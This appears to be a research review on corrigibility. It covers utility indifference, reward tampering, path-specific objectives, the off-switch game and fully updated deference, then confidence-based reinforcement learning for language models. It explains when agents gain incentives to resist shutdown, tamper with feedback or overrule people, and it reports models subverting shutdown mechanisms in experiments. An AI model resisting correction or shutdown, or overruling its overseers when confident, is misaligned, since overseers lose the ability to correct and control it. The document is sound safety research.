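Suppose the agent expects 10 points if it keeps its present goal, u, and 1 point if it switches to a new goal, v. After the switch, it receives its score under v, minus the 1 point it expected from v, plus the 10 it expected from u. It therefore expects 10 points whether or not the switch happens. Armstrong proves that such an agent pursues u as if no change were coming, pursues v after the switch, and gains nothing by blocking the change, encouraging it or influencing which new goal people choose.

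The last term only makes sense if the switch has some chance of failing. Armstrong's design sends the signal through a random process that almost always lets it pass. The agent can then calculate what it would have earned without the switch, and nobody has to give it false beliefs.

The main objection is that an indifferent agent doesn't protect the arrangements for changing its goal. It might dismantle the equipment that receives the signal if it needs the parts, or build other agents without that equipment. It also doesn't care about the goal it will have later. An agent that is a banker today and expects to become a doctor tomorrow will destroy a stethoscope for a tiny gain today, because the compensation cancels the future loss. Armstrong concedes these points, which come partly from work with Soares and others.

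If the agent earned an information bonus b for settling on a new goal, it would expect 10 + b with the switch and 10 without it, so it would try to cause the switch. Armstrong notes that adding a preference for learning would destroy the agent's indifference, but that designers could at least calculate by how much.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a newer way to remove the incentive. The agent can refuse any change to its goal without losing anything by refusing. Each action's reward is what the original goal would expect from that action if the agent refused, plus a small bonus δ for choosing to accept:

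reward = expected value of the action if the agent refuses changes + δ if it accepts them

Suppose an agent has to cross a room where it may receive a request to shut down. Going straight to its target is worth 10 points if it refuses requests, and a detour to disable them is worth 9. If δ is 0.1, the agent earns 10.1 by going straight and accepting requests, 10 by going straight and refusing, and 9.1 by taking the detour and accepting, so it goes straight and accepts. It receives the reward when it selects an action, before carrying it out, so it can't increase that reward by tampering with its goal afterwards.

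Hudson gives the agent a reward of δ for being willing to accept a change, whether or not a change arrives. One experiment shows why this matters. An agent earned reward for picking ripe and unripe fruit, but if it picked unripe fruit under supervision, it received an update that made it pick only ripe fruit. When Hudson gave an agent a large reward for each update, it often ignored ripe fruit right next to it and went after supervised fruit to get updated. A bonus for becoming certain creates the same kind of incentive, because it rewards the agent for having its goal changed.

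Hudson's method came closest to the intended behaviour in this test. In another grid, the agent had to leave one shutdown channel alone and disable an unauthorised one. Agents trained with Hudson's method usually succeeded, while agents trained in other ways almost never did. In a separate test on language models, just describing the new goal in their instructions also greatly reduced their attempts to avoid shutdown.

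But the method requires good predictions of what the agent would have earned by refusing, and the grids were very simple. Hudson also points out that an agent may do a lot of damage before anyone corrects it, or block corrections by accident. Since the reward assumes the goal stays the same, the agent has no reason to find out whether the goal is wrong.

### Tampering with feedback

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses diagrams to trace how an agent could gain from interfering with its own goal. Arrows show possible influences among the agent's actions, the state of the world, people's feedback and the reward. The agent can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from an action to a reward.

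The example is a grid with rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function rewards rocks until the agent walks past the user, which corrects it. The agent can also step on two tiles that change how much it earns for each kind of object. The table shows what five kinds of ideal agent do.

| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Makes both objects valuable, then collects both |
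| Judges the future by its present reward function, and plans for later changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Judges the future by its present reward function, and plans as if it will never change | Leaves the tiles alone, lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |
| Treats the user's true goal as an unknown fact | Goes to the user to learn the goal, then collects diamonds |
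| Uses the goal it would have had under a safe default policy | Predicts the user's correction and collects diamonds |

The agent in the third row has no incentive to influence its future reward function, but it also does not plan for it to change. The last two agents can prepare for several possible goals, which may make them more careful about side effects.

Those two agents have uninfluenceable learning processes, and their only reason to interfere with the user's feedback would be to make it more informative. Everitt and colleagues warn that even this can be dangerous, because an agent might forcefully interrogate someone to learn her preferences.

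An agent that treats the goal as an unknown fact also needs a model of how people's feedback relates to what they want. It can't learn this model from experience, because it never observes the true goal, so the designer has to supply it. If the model is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. An agent with a default policy avoids this problem but may ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the default. For example, if the user changes her mind after seeing the agent break something that the default policy would have left intact, the agent may carry on as before.

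The guarantees also depend on assumptions about the diagram, including that rewards don't depend directly on the user's feedback. A bonus for certainty about the goal breaks this assumption if the software calculates it from the user's answers, because there is then a direct path from an action, through the answers, to the reward. The agent could gain by making her answers more definite, even if less accurate. Everitt and colleagues leave the incentives created by intrinsic rewards to future work.

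*The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes from this line of work that an agent has a "formally derived" incentive to modify human oversight that stands between it and its goal. The diagrams alone support only a weaker claim. A missing path rules out an incentive, but a path shows only that one is possible, and whether it exists depends on the rewards. In the rocks and diamonds example, the ordinary agent does have the incentive, because changing the tiles increases its reward.

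Everitt and colleagues suggest a way for an agent to learn about its goal while people remain able to correct the learning process. The agent would treat the goal as an unknown fact but plan as if the process for learning it will never change. It would then have no reason to stop people from replacing that process if it proved faulty.

### Leaving some effects out of the score

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise several of these remedies. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Examples include a person's political beliefs and an agent's own reward function. Their agent scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under a default action, but still counts the action's other effects.

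In Farquhar and colleagues' simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path. The long path earns 1 point, and the short path earns 10 if the agent first pushes the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate and score every plan as if the person were still on the path. Pushing then achieves nothing, so the agent takes the long path.

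Unlike a penalty for side effects, this doesn't make the agent try to keep the person where they are. If the agent makes a random move in 10% of steps, it sometimes pushes the person in by accident and then takes the short path, which raises its average reward to 1.43. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, but it means the agent will exploit a harmful change it didn't plan.

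For an agent learning its goal, the delicate part is the goal itself. Farquhar and colleagues show that Armstrong and colleagues' remedy, and several of those studied by Everitt and colleagues, amount to different choices of default. One option is to simulate what would have happened under a trusted policy. Another is to assume a rule for how people's preferences change, and the simplest is to hold them fixed as they are now.

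Farquhar and colleagues tested all three on Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommender, treating users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty to the service. Preferences drifted less than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Krueger's remedy, moving recommenders between groups of users, slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it, because it also made the recommenders more accurate.

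None of the methods stopped the drift. Simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed them. This is the main objection to path-specific objectives, which remove the agent's reason to change something, though the agent can still change it as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues say the method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They know of no general way to prove that something is stable.

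The problem is worse when the best action for the task is also harmful. Farquhar and colleagues credit this concern to *Counterfactual control incentives*, by Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman. For example, the content that most interests someone now might also radicalise them, and a recommender with no incentive to change their views would still show it. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) uses the term "impact incentive" to cover both deliberate influence and predictable side effects like this one.

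The method also needs a correct diagram of what affects what. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't reveal how much of an action's effect passes through the delicate part, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions. For example, the chatbot tutor described earlier earned a bonus for certainty and talked its students into preferring hands-on activities. A designer could calculate the bonus from what each student would have said to a neutral tutor, so that steering the student would earn nothing. The designer could run the conversation with the neutral tutor if the students were simulated, but would have to predict it for a real student.

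## Checking whether the agent still accepts correction once it is certain

An agent that treats its user's goal as unknown has a reason to accept her corrections, because it can learn about the goal from each one. But the more it learns, the less it can learn from her next correction, and a reward for certainty can speed this up. A reviewer therefore needs to know how long the agent will keep letting a person approve or stop its actions.

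### A goal that only the person knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defines assistance games. A person and a robot act in the same world and earn the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. To act optimally, the robot needs to track only the current state of the world and its own beliefs about θ.

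Sharing a reward gives her a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so the designer doesn't have to add a bonus for either. In one example, she makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52, her own two items would be worth slightly more if both were paperclips (1.04) than if she made one of each (1.00). But the robot might then conclude that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8, when 50 of each would be worth 50. She does better to make one of each, as long as the robot takes this as a sign that she values both about equally.

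### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea to a robot that a person can switch off. The robot moves first. It is considering an action worth U points to the person, but it doesn't know U, which could be negative.

| Robot's move | Result if she would allow the action | Result if she would switch the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | U | U |
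| Propose the action and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Acting without asking includes anything that takes the decision away from her, such as disabling the switch.

Suppose she allows the action whenever U is positive and switches the robot off whenever U is negative. Waiting then gives the robot U when U is positive and zero otherwise. This is never worse than the other two moves, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Even a robot that is 99% sure of its plan prefers to wait, because her decision can only prevent a mistake.

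This works only if her decision depends on U. If lightning triggered the switch half the time, regardless of what the robot was about to do, waiting would give half the average value of acting. That is never more than the robot would get from the better of its other two moves.

Whether the robot should wait for a person's decision also depends on how reliable she is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the person never makes a mistake. They think a robot should sometimes refuse to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

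### When the agent stops deferring

Suppose an action is worth 10 points with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the person judges it wrongly 2% of the time. The agent's two main options are worth:

acting alone = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)

deferring = 0.98 × 10p − 0.02 × 10(1 − p) = 10(p − 0.02)

When the agent is 60% sure the action is good, acting alone is worth 2 points and deferring is worth 5.8, so it defers. At 99%, acting alone is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.7, so it goes ahead without asking. The two options are equal at 98%. (Below 2%, the agent switches itself off.)

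Bayes' rule explains the threshold. Her objection would lower the agent's confidence that the action is good from 60% to 3%, but from 99% only to 67%, because the agent would then consider it twice as likely that she has made a mistake as that the action is bad. If the agent started at 98%, her objection would lower its confidence to 50%.

In this example, the threshold is one minus her error rate, so an agent that expects her to be wrong 30% of the time stops deferring at 70%. This may happen if the agent has information she lacks. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even an agent with the right goal to resist shutdown. Higher stakes make an agent that recognises them defer for longer. If a bad action would lose 1,000 points instead of 10, the agent keeps deferring until it is 99.98% sure.

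Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the same model of human error as Emmons and colleagues, with most mistakes happening when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then:

incentive to defer = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × chance that she overrules it

Responsiveness is how much more likely the human is, on average, to allow the action for each extra point of U, the action's value to her. As the robot learns, the variance of its estimate of U (σ²) shrinks, and its incentive to defer to her eventually disappears or becomes negative.

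A designer could keep the robot deferring by making it less certain than its evidence justifies. But in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

### How a bonus for certainty changes the timing

Suppose the agent is 60% sure that the action is right and can read old messages from its user, each of which has an 80% chance of being correct. Three consecutive messages in favour of the action would raise its confidence to 86%, 96% and then 99%, which is past the threshold.

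If the agent loses 0.1 points for each message it reads, it has no reason to read any. It would have to read at least three before its best move could change, losing 0.3 points, and even complete certainty would earn it at most 0.2 points more than deferring.

Suppose the designer adds three points for each bit of uncertainty the agent removes before it makes its move. If the messages all favour the action, the agent expects a bonus of 0.80 points from reading the first, 0.42 from the second and 0.14 from the third. Each bonus is more than the 0.1 points it loses by reading a message, so it keeps reading. There is a 31% chance that all three messages favour the action, in which case the agent stops deferring. Without the bonus, it would have asked her straight away.

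If the messages are real evidence, the agent is right to be 99% sure. But an agent rewarded for certainty could also reach 99% by reading one favourable message three times and counting it as three messages. It should then be only 86% sure, and at that confidence deferring is worth 8.4 points and acting alone 7.1. The agent would still act alone, because it is 99% sure.

### Lasting uncertainty without learning

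In the forum post *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* (2019), Michael Cohen, one of Inq's designers, points out that uncertainty about its goal is not always enough to make an agent defer. If the agent doesn't expect any future observation to change its beliefs about the goal, it acts as if its goal were the average of all the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. Cohen suggests that an agent is cautious because of the information it still expects to gain.

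The table applies this to the earlier example and adds a person whose judgement is no better than a coin toss.

| Agent's confidence | Person's error rate | Uncertainty (bits) | Expected information from her answer (bits) | Acting alone | Deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 0.97 | 0.83 | 2 | 5.8 |
| 97% | 2% | 0.19 | 0.14 | 9.4 | 9.5 |
| 99% | 2% | 0.08 | 0.05 | 9.8 | 9.7 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.97 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

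An agent that is 60% sure defers to a reliable person but not to one who guesses, although it is equally uncertain in both cases. An agent that is 97% sure is far less uncertain but still defers to the reliable person.

Expected information also doesn't show whether the agent will still accept correction. When the agent is 99% certain, it expects to learn something from the person's answer, but the value of that information is zero because no answer would change what it thinks is best.

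Cohen also warns that an agent's expected information gain falls towards zero over time, as it does for Inq. By then, the agent needs to have a good grasp of the true goal. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah adds that its grasp doesn't have to be perfect. A household robot, for example, can do its job without ever finding the ideal cleaning schedule.

### Fully updated deference

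In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into an objection to relying on uncertainty at all.

In its example, an AI thinks that one of three goals is right and that people know which. The AI starts to pursue goal 1 and sees its programmers approach the shutdown button. It concludes that goal 1 is wrong and that goals 2 and 3 are equally likely to be right. Suppose it would score 90 by pursuing the right goal and 0 by pursuing a wrong one. A compromise between goals 2 and 3 would score 50 whichever of them is right. If the AI shuts down, people will pursue the right goal less skilfully and score 60.

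| Option | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Keep pursuing goal 1 | 0 |
| Switch to goal 2, or to goal 3 | 45 |
| Compromise between goals 2 and 3 | 50 |
| Shut down and leave it to people | 60 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out which goal is right, then pursue it | 90 |

The last option gives the AI a reason to resist being shut down. Without that option, it would shut down willingly, even though people are worse at the task. The AI can have this reason before it is certain, as long as it expects to find out later.

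A designer can't block the last option by making the AI believe that it can't learn the goal by observing people without also removing its reason to shut down. The AI shuts down only if it expects people to behave differently depending on which goal is right, which would let it learn from their behaviour. If nothing could resolve its uncertainty, it would pursue the average of the goals, as in Cohen's argument.

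Arbital suggests that the agent would have to believe its own reasoning about the goal will end up wrong, even after it has taken that belief into account. Nobody has shown how to build such an agent.

### Whether refusing would be a mistake

Defenders of assistance games reply that the AI's refusal to shut down benefits people if they want goal 2 or goal 3, because they get 90 when it refuses and only 60 when it obeys. The refusal harms them if the AI's list of possible goals never included the right one. Suppose people want a fourth goal, under which the AI's plan scores −1,000. The AI gave that goal a probability of zero, so it still expects 90.

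Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is uncertain only about the colour, so it would welcome corrections about that, but no objection to the paperclips themselves could change its plan.

Shah, in the comments on Cohen's post, also finds fully updated deference unconvincing. His other worries are that designers will find it hard to write a list of possible goals that is guaranteed to include the true one, and to specify how people's behaviour relates to their goals, which the AI can't learn from experience. If designers could solve both problems, Shah would accept an AI that prevented people from shutting it down. He calls such an AI "aligned but not corrigible", meaning it would have the right goal but wouldn't accept correction.

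Even if all of this is true, critics can still object that designers want an off switch because they don't trust themselves to list the agent's possible goals correctly, and the agent's uncertainty among those goals doesn't protect them if the list is wrong. A designer who could write a good list might also do better to have a less powerful system learn the goal from it first, then inspect the result before giving that goal to a more powerful agent.

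The approach could still be useful while the agent has a lot left to learn, because it then has a reason to defer. Its designers could use that time to improve its model of people. How much time they have depends on how quickly the agent learns, which a bonus for certainty may affect.

### Certainty from a faulty model

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can remove a robot's reason to defer. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one worth 2 points if the person has one kind of preference and −50 if she has another. The two preferences are equally likely. There is a 10% chance that a programmer made a sign error that causes the robot to score the −50 outcome as +54.

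The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever she says, because it expects either 2 or 54 points, and both are better than 1. It can learn exactly which preference she has, but it draws the wrong conclusion about what to do. This loses 50 points in 5% of games, or 2.5 points per game on average. She can't make up for that with any strategy, because she can never earn more than 2 points. Adding an off switch doesn't help, since the faulty robot has no reason to obey it.

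The proof that an uncertain robot defers assumes that its beliefs are correct given the evidence. A robot with a faulty model violates this assumption, and more evidence doesn't necessarily fix the model.

Carey then tries several repairs:

- Programmers can force the robot to shut down on command. The person can then order the safe action followed by a shutdown, which earns her 0.9 points on average. But if the faulty robot can find a way around the place where she can give that command, it takes it.
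- A large reward for shutting down makes the robot obey, but it then shuts down even when nothing is wrong.
- A simple version of Armstrong's compensation for a change of goal works if avoiding the switch costs the robot slightly more than leaving it alone. It fails if the robot gains slightly by avoiding it.

Milli and colleagues proposed a trial period, after which the robot keeps following orders if it has predicted the person's choices poorly. Carey's counterexample is a robot whose software treats two actions as the same one. The person always picks the good action, so the robot records a perfect prediction each time, and after the trial it picks the bad action forever.

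Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be small enough for engineers to verify and should work even if the rest of the system is wrong. Carey also says the system should have a slight incentive to keep the mechanism. Carey thinks this is feasible but doesn't provide a design.

### Listening without obeying

Even without programming errors, an agent may have good reasons, by its own standards, not to defer. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers Rob, an AI assistant that could book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to have any value to her from −10 to 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Deferring is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects her real preference. But Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer doesn't reflect her real preference,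 Rob books without asking.

Rob would still be willing to listen. If the chance of a misleading answer is 2%, deferring is worth about 39.7. Hearing her answer and then deciding for itself is worth 40, because Rob would book whatever she said. Neth argues that wanting information from someone is different from doing what she says.

A bonus for information makes this distinction more important. In the earlier example, the agent that was 99% sure expected 0.05 bits from the user's answer. If the bonus of three points per bit also covers her answer, the answer is worth 0.15 points, more than the 0.1 the agent loses by deferring. The bonus therefore makes the agent defer if it has to do so to hear her answer, but if it can hear her answer without following it, it can collect the bonus and still overrule her.

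Neth also argues that an agent may not value learning. The off-switch result resembles a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected value and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Designers might prefer an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, but such an agent sometimes avoids information because it could be misleading. Exact Bayesian updating is also too difficult for computers in general, so an advanced agent should allow that it might update incorrectly. In some situations, it would then be rational to refuse free information.

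Neth accepts that Rob is right to overrule Alice when her answer is probably a mistake, provided Rob's prior is reasonable. But researchers proposed making agents uncertain about the goal so that designers wouldn't have to specify it correctly, and now designers have to specify the prior correctly instead. Neth doesn't estimate how often real agents would refuse to defer, but argues that a single refusal could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible.

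### Giving shutdown priority

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, rework the off-switch game so that the robot learns from examples of a person's choices. They prove that the robot always stays under her supervision if she is perfectly rational. If she makes mistakes, it does so only if it keeps track of how uncertain it is about her preferences, which a robot that learns a single best guess does not do. Keeping track of uncertainty doesn't guarantee deference, as the agent at 99% shows.

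Benavoli and colleagues also find that the way designers collect feedback can make a person look less reliable than she is. If she has to choose between two options that she can't compare, she may choose differently each time, and the robot treats the inconsistency as error. In the earlier example, raising her apparent error rate from 2% to 10% would lower the robot's threshold for acting alone from 98% to 90%. They recommend letting people say when they can't compare the options.

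One proposal for shutdown gives obedience strict priority over the task. The agent first compares its plans by whether they obey a shutdown instruction, and considers the task only when choosing among plans that are equal in that respect. No amount of task reward can then outweigh the instruction, however certain the agent is. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) also ranks separate rewards in a strict order and doesn't rely on uncertainty about people's preferences.

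Giving shutdown instructions strict priority would have avoided the refusals in the off-switch game, but the agent would also obey the toddler in the car. Designers would still have to define what counts as a shutdown instruction and who may give one. A sign error in that part of the program could be as harmful as the one in Carey's example.

Telling a language model to give shutdown priority may not ensure that it complies. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than when it was in the user's message, even though developers generally intend the system prompt to take precedence.

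### The assumptions that matter most

The two sides mostly disagree about whether a designer can give the agent a set of possible goals that includes the right one, along with a correct model of how people's behaviour relates to it. If the designer can, a well-calibrated agent overrules people only when their objections are probably mistaken, or when the stakes make overruling them worthwhile on average. Otherwise, the agent can be just as confident when it overrules people who are right. Carey's and Neth's examples suggest that designers shouldn't count on meeting both requirements, though neither shows how often a real system would fail.

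How soon an agent stops accepting a person's corrections depends on whether it can get the same information elsewhere. *The Veto Variable* lists having no other source as a condition for deference, along with calibrated uncertainty and a person whose interventions are informative. An agent that can read someone's messages or predict her answers depends on her less than the robot in the off-switch game depends on its human.

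A reviewer can look for the confidence level at which an agent stops accepting correction by giving it increasingly strong evidence for an action in a simulator, objecting each time, and recording when it stops obeying. Some of the evidence should be strong but misleading, and the agent should be able to either consult the person overseeing it or bypass her. Objections to things the agent has never treated as uncertain are especially useful, because an agent may accept every correction about what colour of paperclips to make but ignore an objection to making paperclips at all. The reviewer should repeat the test with the certainty bonus switched off, and again after further training, since an agent that obeyed at 90% confidence may not obey at 99%.

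## Training language models on their own confidence or novelty

The certainty bonuses in the off-switch examples were hypothetical, but researchers do train language models to be more certain of their own answers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then draws one. To improve a model's reasoning, developers usually reward answers that match a known solution or pass a test. Reinforcement learning from internal feedback bases the reward on the model's own outputs and probabilities, so it needs no known solutions.

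### How confidence becomes a reward

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, proposed a version called Intuitor. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, seven in the main experiments.
2. The software scores each answer by how confident the model was while writing it.
3. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation.
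4. It makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Steps 3 and 4 come from a standard method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which developers normally use with scores from checking the answers. Three common ways to score an answer without checking it are:

token-entropy reward = − average over tokens of H(p)

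self-certainty = average over tokens of KL(uniform ‖ p)

agreement = share of the sampled answers that reach the same final result

Here p is the model's set of probabilities for the next token, and "uniform" gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses the first formula and Intuitor uses the second.

Suppose a model writes two solutions to 17 × 6, a careless one that ends in 112 and a careful one that ends in the correct answer, 102. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the model's vocabulary has only two tokens. The model gives its preferred token a probability of 90% at every step of the careless solution and 60% at every step of the careful one.

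| Score | Wrong solution | Right solution |
|---|---|---|
| Token-entropy reward | −0.47 bits | −0.97 bits |
| Self-certainty | 0.74 bits | 0.03 bits |
| Either score after step 3 | +1 | −1 |

Both scores make the wrong solution more likely. In a group of two, step 3 turns any difference into +1 and −1, so the wrong solution would be reinforced just as strongly if the model were only slightly more confident in it.

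Rewarding agreement can fail in the same way. If the model writes ten solutions, and seven give the wrong answer, 112, while three give the right one, each wrong solution scores 0.7 and each right one 0.3. Step 3 turns these scores into +0.65 and −1.53. If the software had checked the answers instead, the wrong solutions would have received −0.65 and the right ones +1.53, so the training signal here is exactly reversed.

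Only one of the two confidence formulas has an upper limit. If the probability of the model's preferred token rises from 90% to 99.9%, the token-entropy reward rises from −0.47 to −0.01 bits, close to its maximum of zero. Self-certainty rises from 0.74 to 3.98 bits and has no maximum, so the model can always increase it by making unlikely tokens even less likely.

### Gains without any answers

Zhao and colleagues trained models on 7,500 competition maths problems without showing them the solutions. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on school maths (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH500), writing programs (LiveCodeBench) and predicting a program's output (CRUXEval).

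| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Matching the most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Models rewarded for self-certainty did nearly as well in maths as models rewarded for correct answers, and did better in programming, which none of these runs included. Zhao and colleagues attribute the advantage in programming to rewarding the whole solution instead of only its final answer.

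The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K. It can't have learned arithmetic from its own confidence, so it must already have had most of the ability. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the early gains in their own runs came mainly from following instructions better, with only a small improvement in reasoning.

### Sharpening what the model already favours

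*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) attributes the gains to sharpening, in which training concentrates probability on the answers the model favoured at the start. Suppose a model faces 100 problems with two possible answers each. It gives its favoured answer a probability of 60% on every problem, and that answer is right on 70 of them. Training then raises the probability of every favoured answer to 100%.

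| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a single attempt | 54% | 70% |
| Right at least once in ten attempts | 99.8% | 70% |
| Probability of the favourite answer | 60% | 100% |
| Favourite answer is right | 70% | 70% |

The model's accuracy rises by 16 points although it has learned no new maths. A user could have got the same 70% from the original model by sampling many answers and taking the most common one. On the 30 problems where the most common answer is wrong, the model's chance of success falls from 40% to zero. The model also goes from slightly underconfident to badly overconfident.

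If the favourite had been right on only 40 of the problems, the same training would have lowered accuracy from 48% to 40%. The method therefore works only if confidence tracks correctness on most problems. Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that it often does, including a finding by Kang and colleagues that self-certainty helps to pick the best of several answers. But that finding concerns a model that isn't changing. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a score that helps to select answers may stop being useful once training optimises it.

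The results also depend on the starting model. Zhang and colleagues found that internal feedback improved base models, which have only learned to predict text, but did little for models already tuned to follow instructions, and often made them worse. They argue that tuned models start with low entropy, so training has less uncertainty left to reduce. They tested this on blends of a base model and its tuned counterpart, and concluded that the method fails when the initial entropy is low. Similarly, Lu and colleagues found that Intuitor, at its best, raised a tuned Llama model's average score on 12 benchmarks from 24.7% to 24.9%, while training on correct answers raised it to 27.6%.

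### How the gains reverse

Zhang and colleagues tested rewards based on self-certainty, token entropy and the average log probability of the answer. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 training steps and then declined, sometimes to below where it had started. One exception was a model specialised in maths, which kept improving. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that all three rewards drive the model's entropy down.

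The model also used words such as "but", "wait" and "because" less often as training went on. It is often uncertain when it writes them because the reasoning could go in several directions, so a reward for certainty discourages them. Models also use these words to start correcting a mistake or justifying a step.

Longer training can leave the model unable to answer. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, cite work by Shafayat and colleagues in which self-training ended with the model giving the same output for every input. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) describes a token-entropy run whose score on a programming benchmark peaked at 15.8% at step 20 and finished at 8.3%. By then the model's responses ran to the maximum length, about 8,174 tokens, with almost no entropy. The penalty for moving away from the original model did not prevent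 this kind of collapse.

Joarder and colleagues observed the opposite change in length when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on self-certainty. By step 60, its responses had shrunk from about 990 tokens to 100, and its entropy had fallen from 3.5 bits to 0.12. The model had learned to write short templates, an easy way to be predictable, much as the surprise-minimising agents ended their games early. The larger Qwen2.5-7B stayed near its original accuracy until step 80, but it also failed, scoring zero on both maths benchmarks from step 100.

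Training on agreement alone failed differently. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.8% at step 120 to zero by step 140. The model was writing long responses that mostly led to the same final answer, and its entropy had risen, so checking only for falling entropy would have missed the failure.

A model's confidence can keep rising while its accuracy falls to zero. When Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor, its average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 between steps 30 and 80, while its accuracy on held-out problems fell from 73.4% to zero. In another case, a model had to list the divisors of 284. It calculated that 284 divided by 2 is 142, then checked its list repeatedly without adding 142. Its self-certainty on this problem was higher at the end of training than at its best checkpoint. These figures show that a rising reward is no evidence of better answers, though they don't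 measure calibration directly, because self-certainty isn't a probability of being right.

### Rewarding agreement and certainty together

In May 2026, Joarder and colleagues proposed a remedy that gives equal weight to self-certainty and agreement among final answers. They standardise the two scores separately because self-certainty has much larger values and would otherwise dominate. A model that writes short, confident templates should lose reward if its final answers disagree, and one that always reaches the same answer through rambling text should lose reward for uncertainty.

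They also limit changes to the few tokens that do most to reduce entropy. For each token, the software calculates:

(log probability − average log probability) × (answer's score − average score)

The product is large when a token was already likely and belonged to a high-scoring answer, so reinforcing it would make the model even more certain. It is also large for unlikely tokens in low-scoring answers. The software penalises changes to the 2% of tokens with the largest products. The table shows how much of its peak GSM8K accuracy each model kept at the end of training.

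| Model | Steps | Correct answers | Self-certainty alone | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 340 | 97.7% | 0% | 88.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 340 | 98.0% | 0% | 95.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 240 | 99.1% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 200 | 99.0% | 80.9% | 97.8% |

These runs show that collapse comes later than with self-certainty alone, but they were too short to show that it never comes. When Joarder and colleagues left out the token penalty on the smallest model, accuracy stayed between 65% and 73% until step 200, then fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260. Had that run ended at step 200, the method would have looked stable. The run with the full method lasted only about 80 steps beyond that collapse, and two of the four models were trained for 240 steps or fewer. Each result also comes from a single run. Joarder and colleagues claim only that the method resists collapse,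 although Lu and colleagues cite the paper under a title that called the method "collapse-free".

### Comparing certainty across the whole answer

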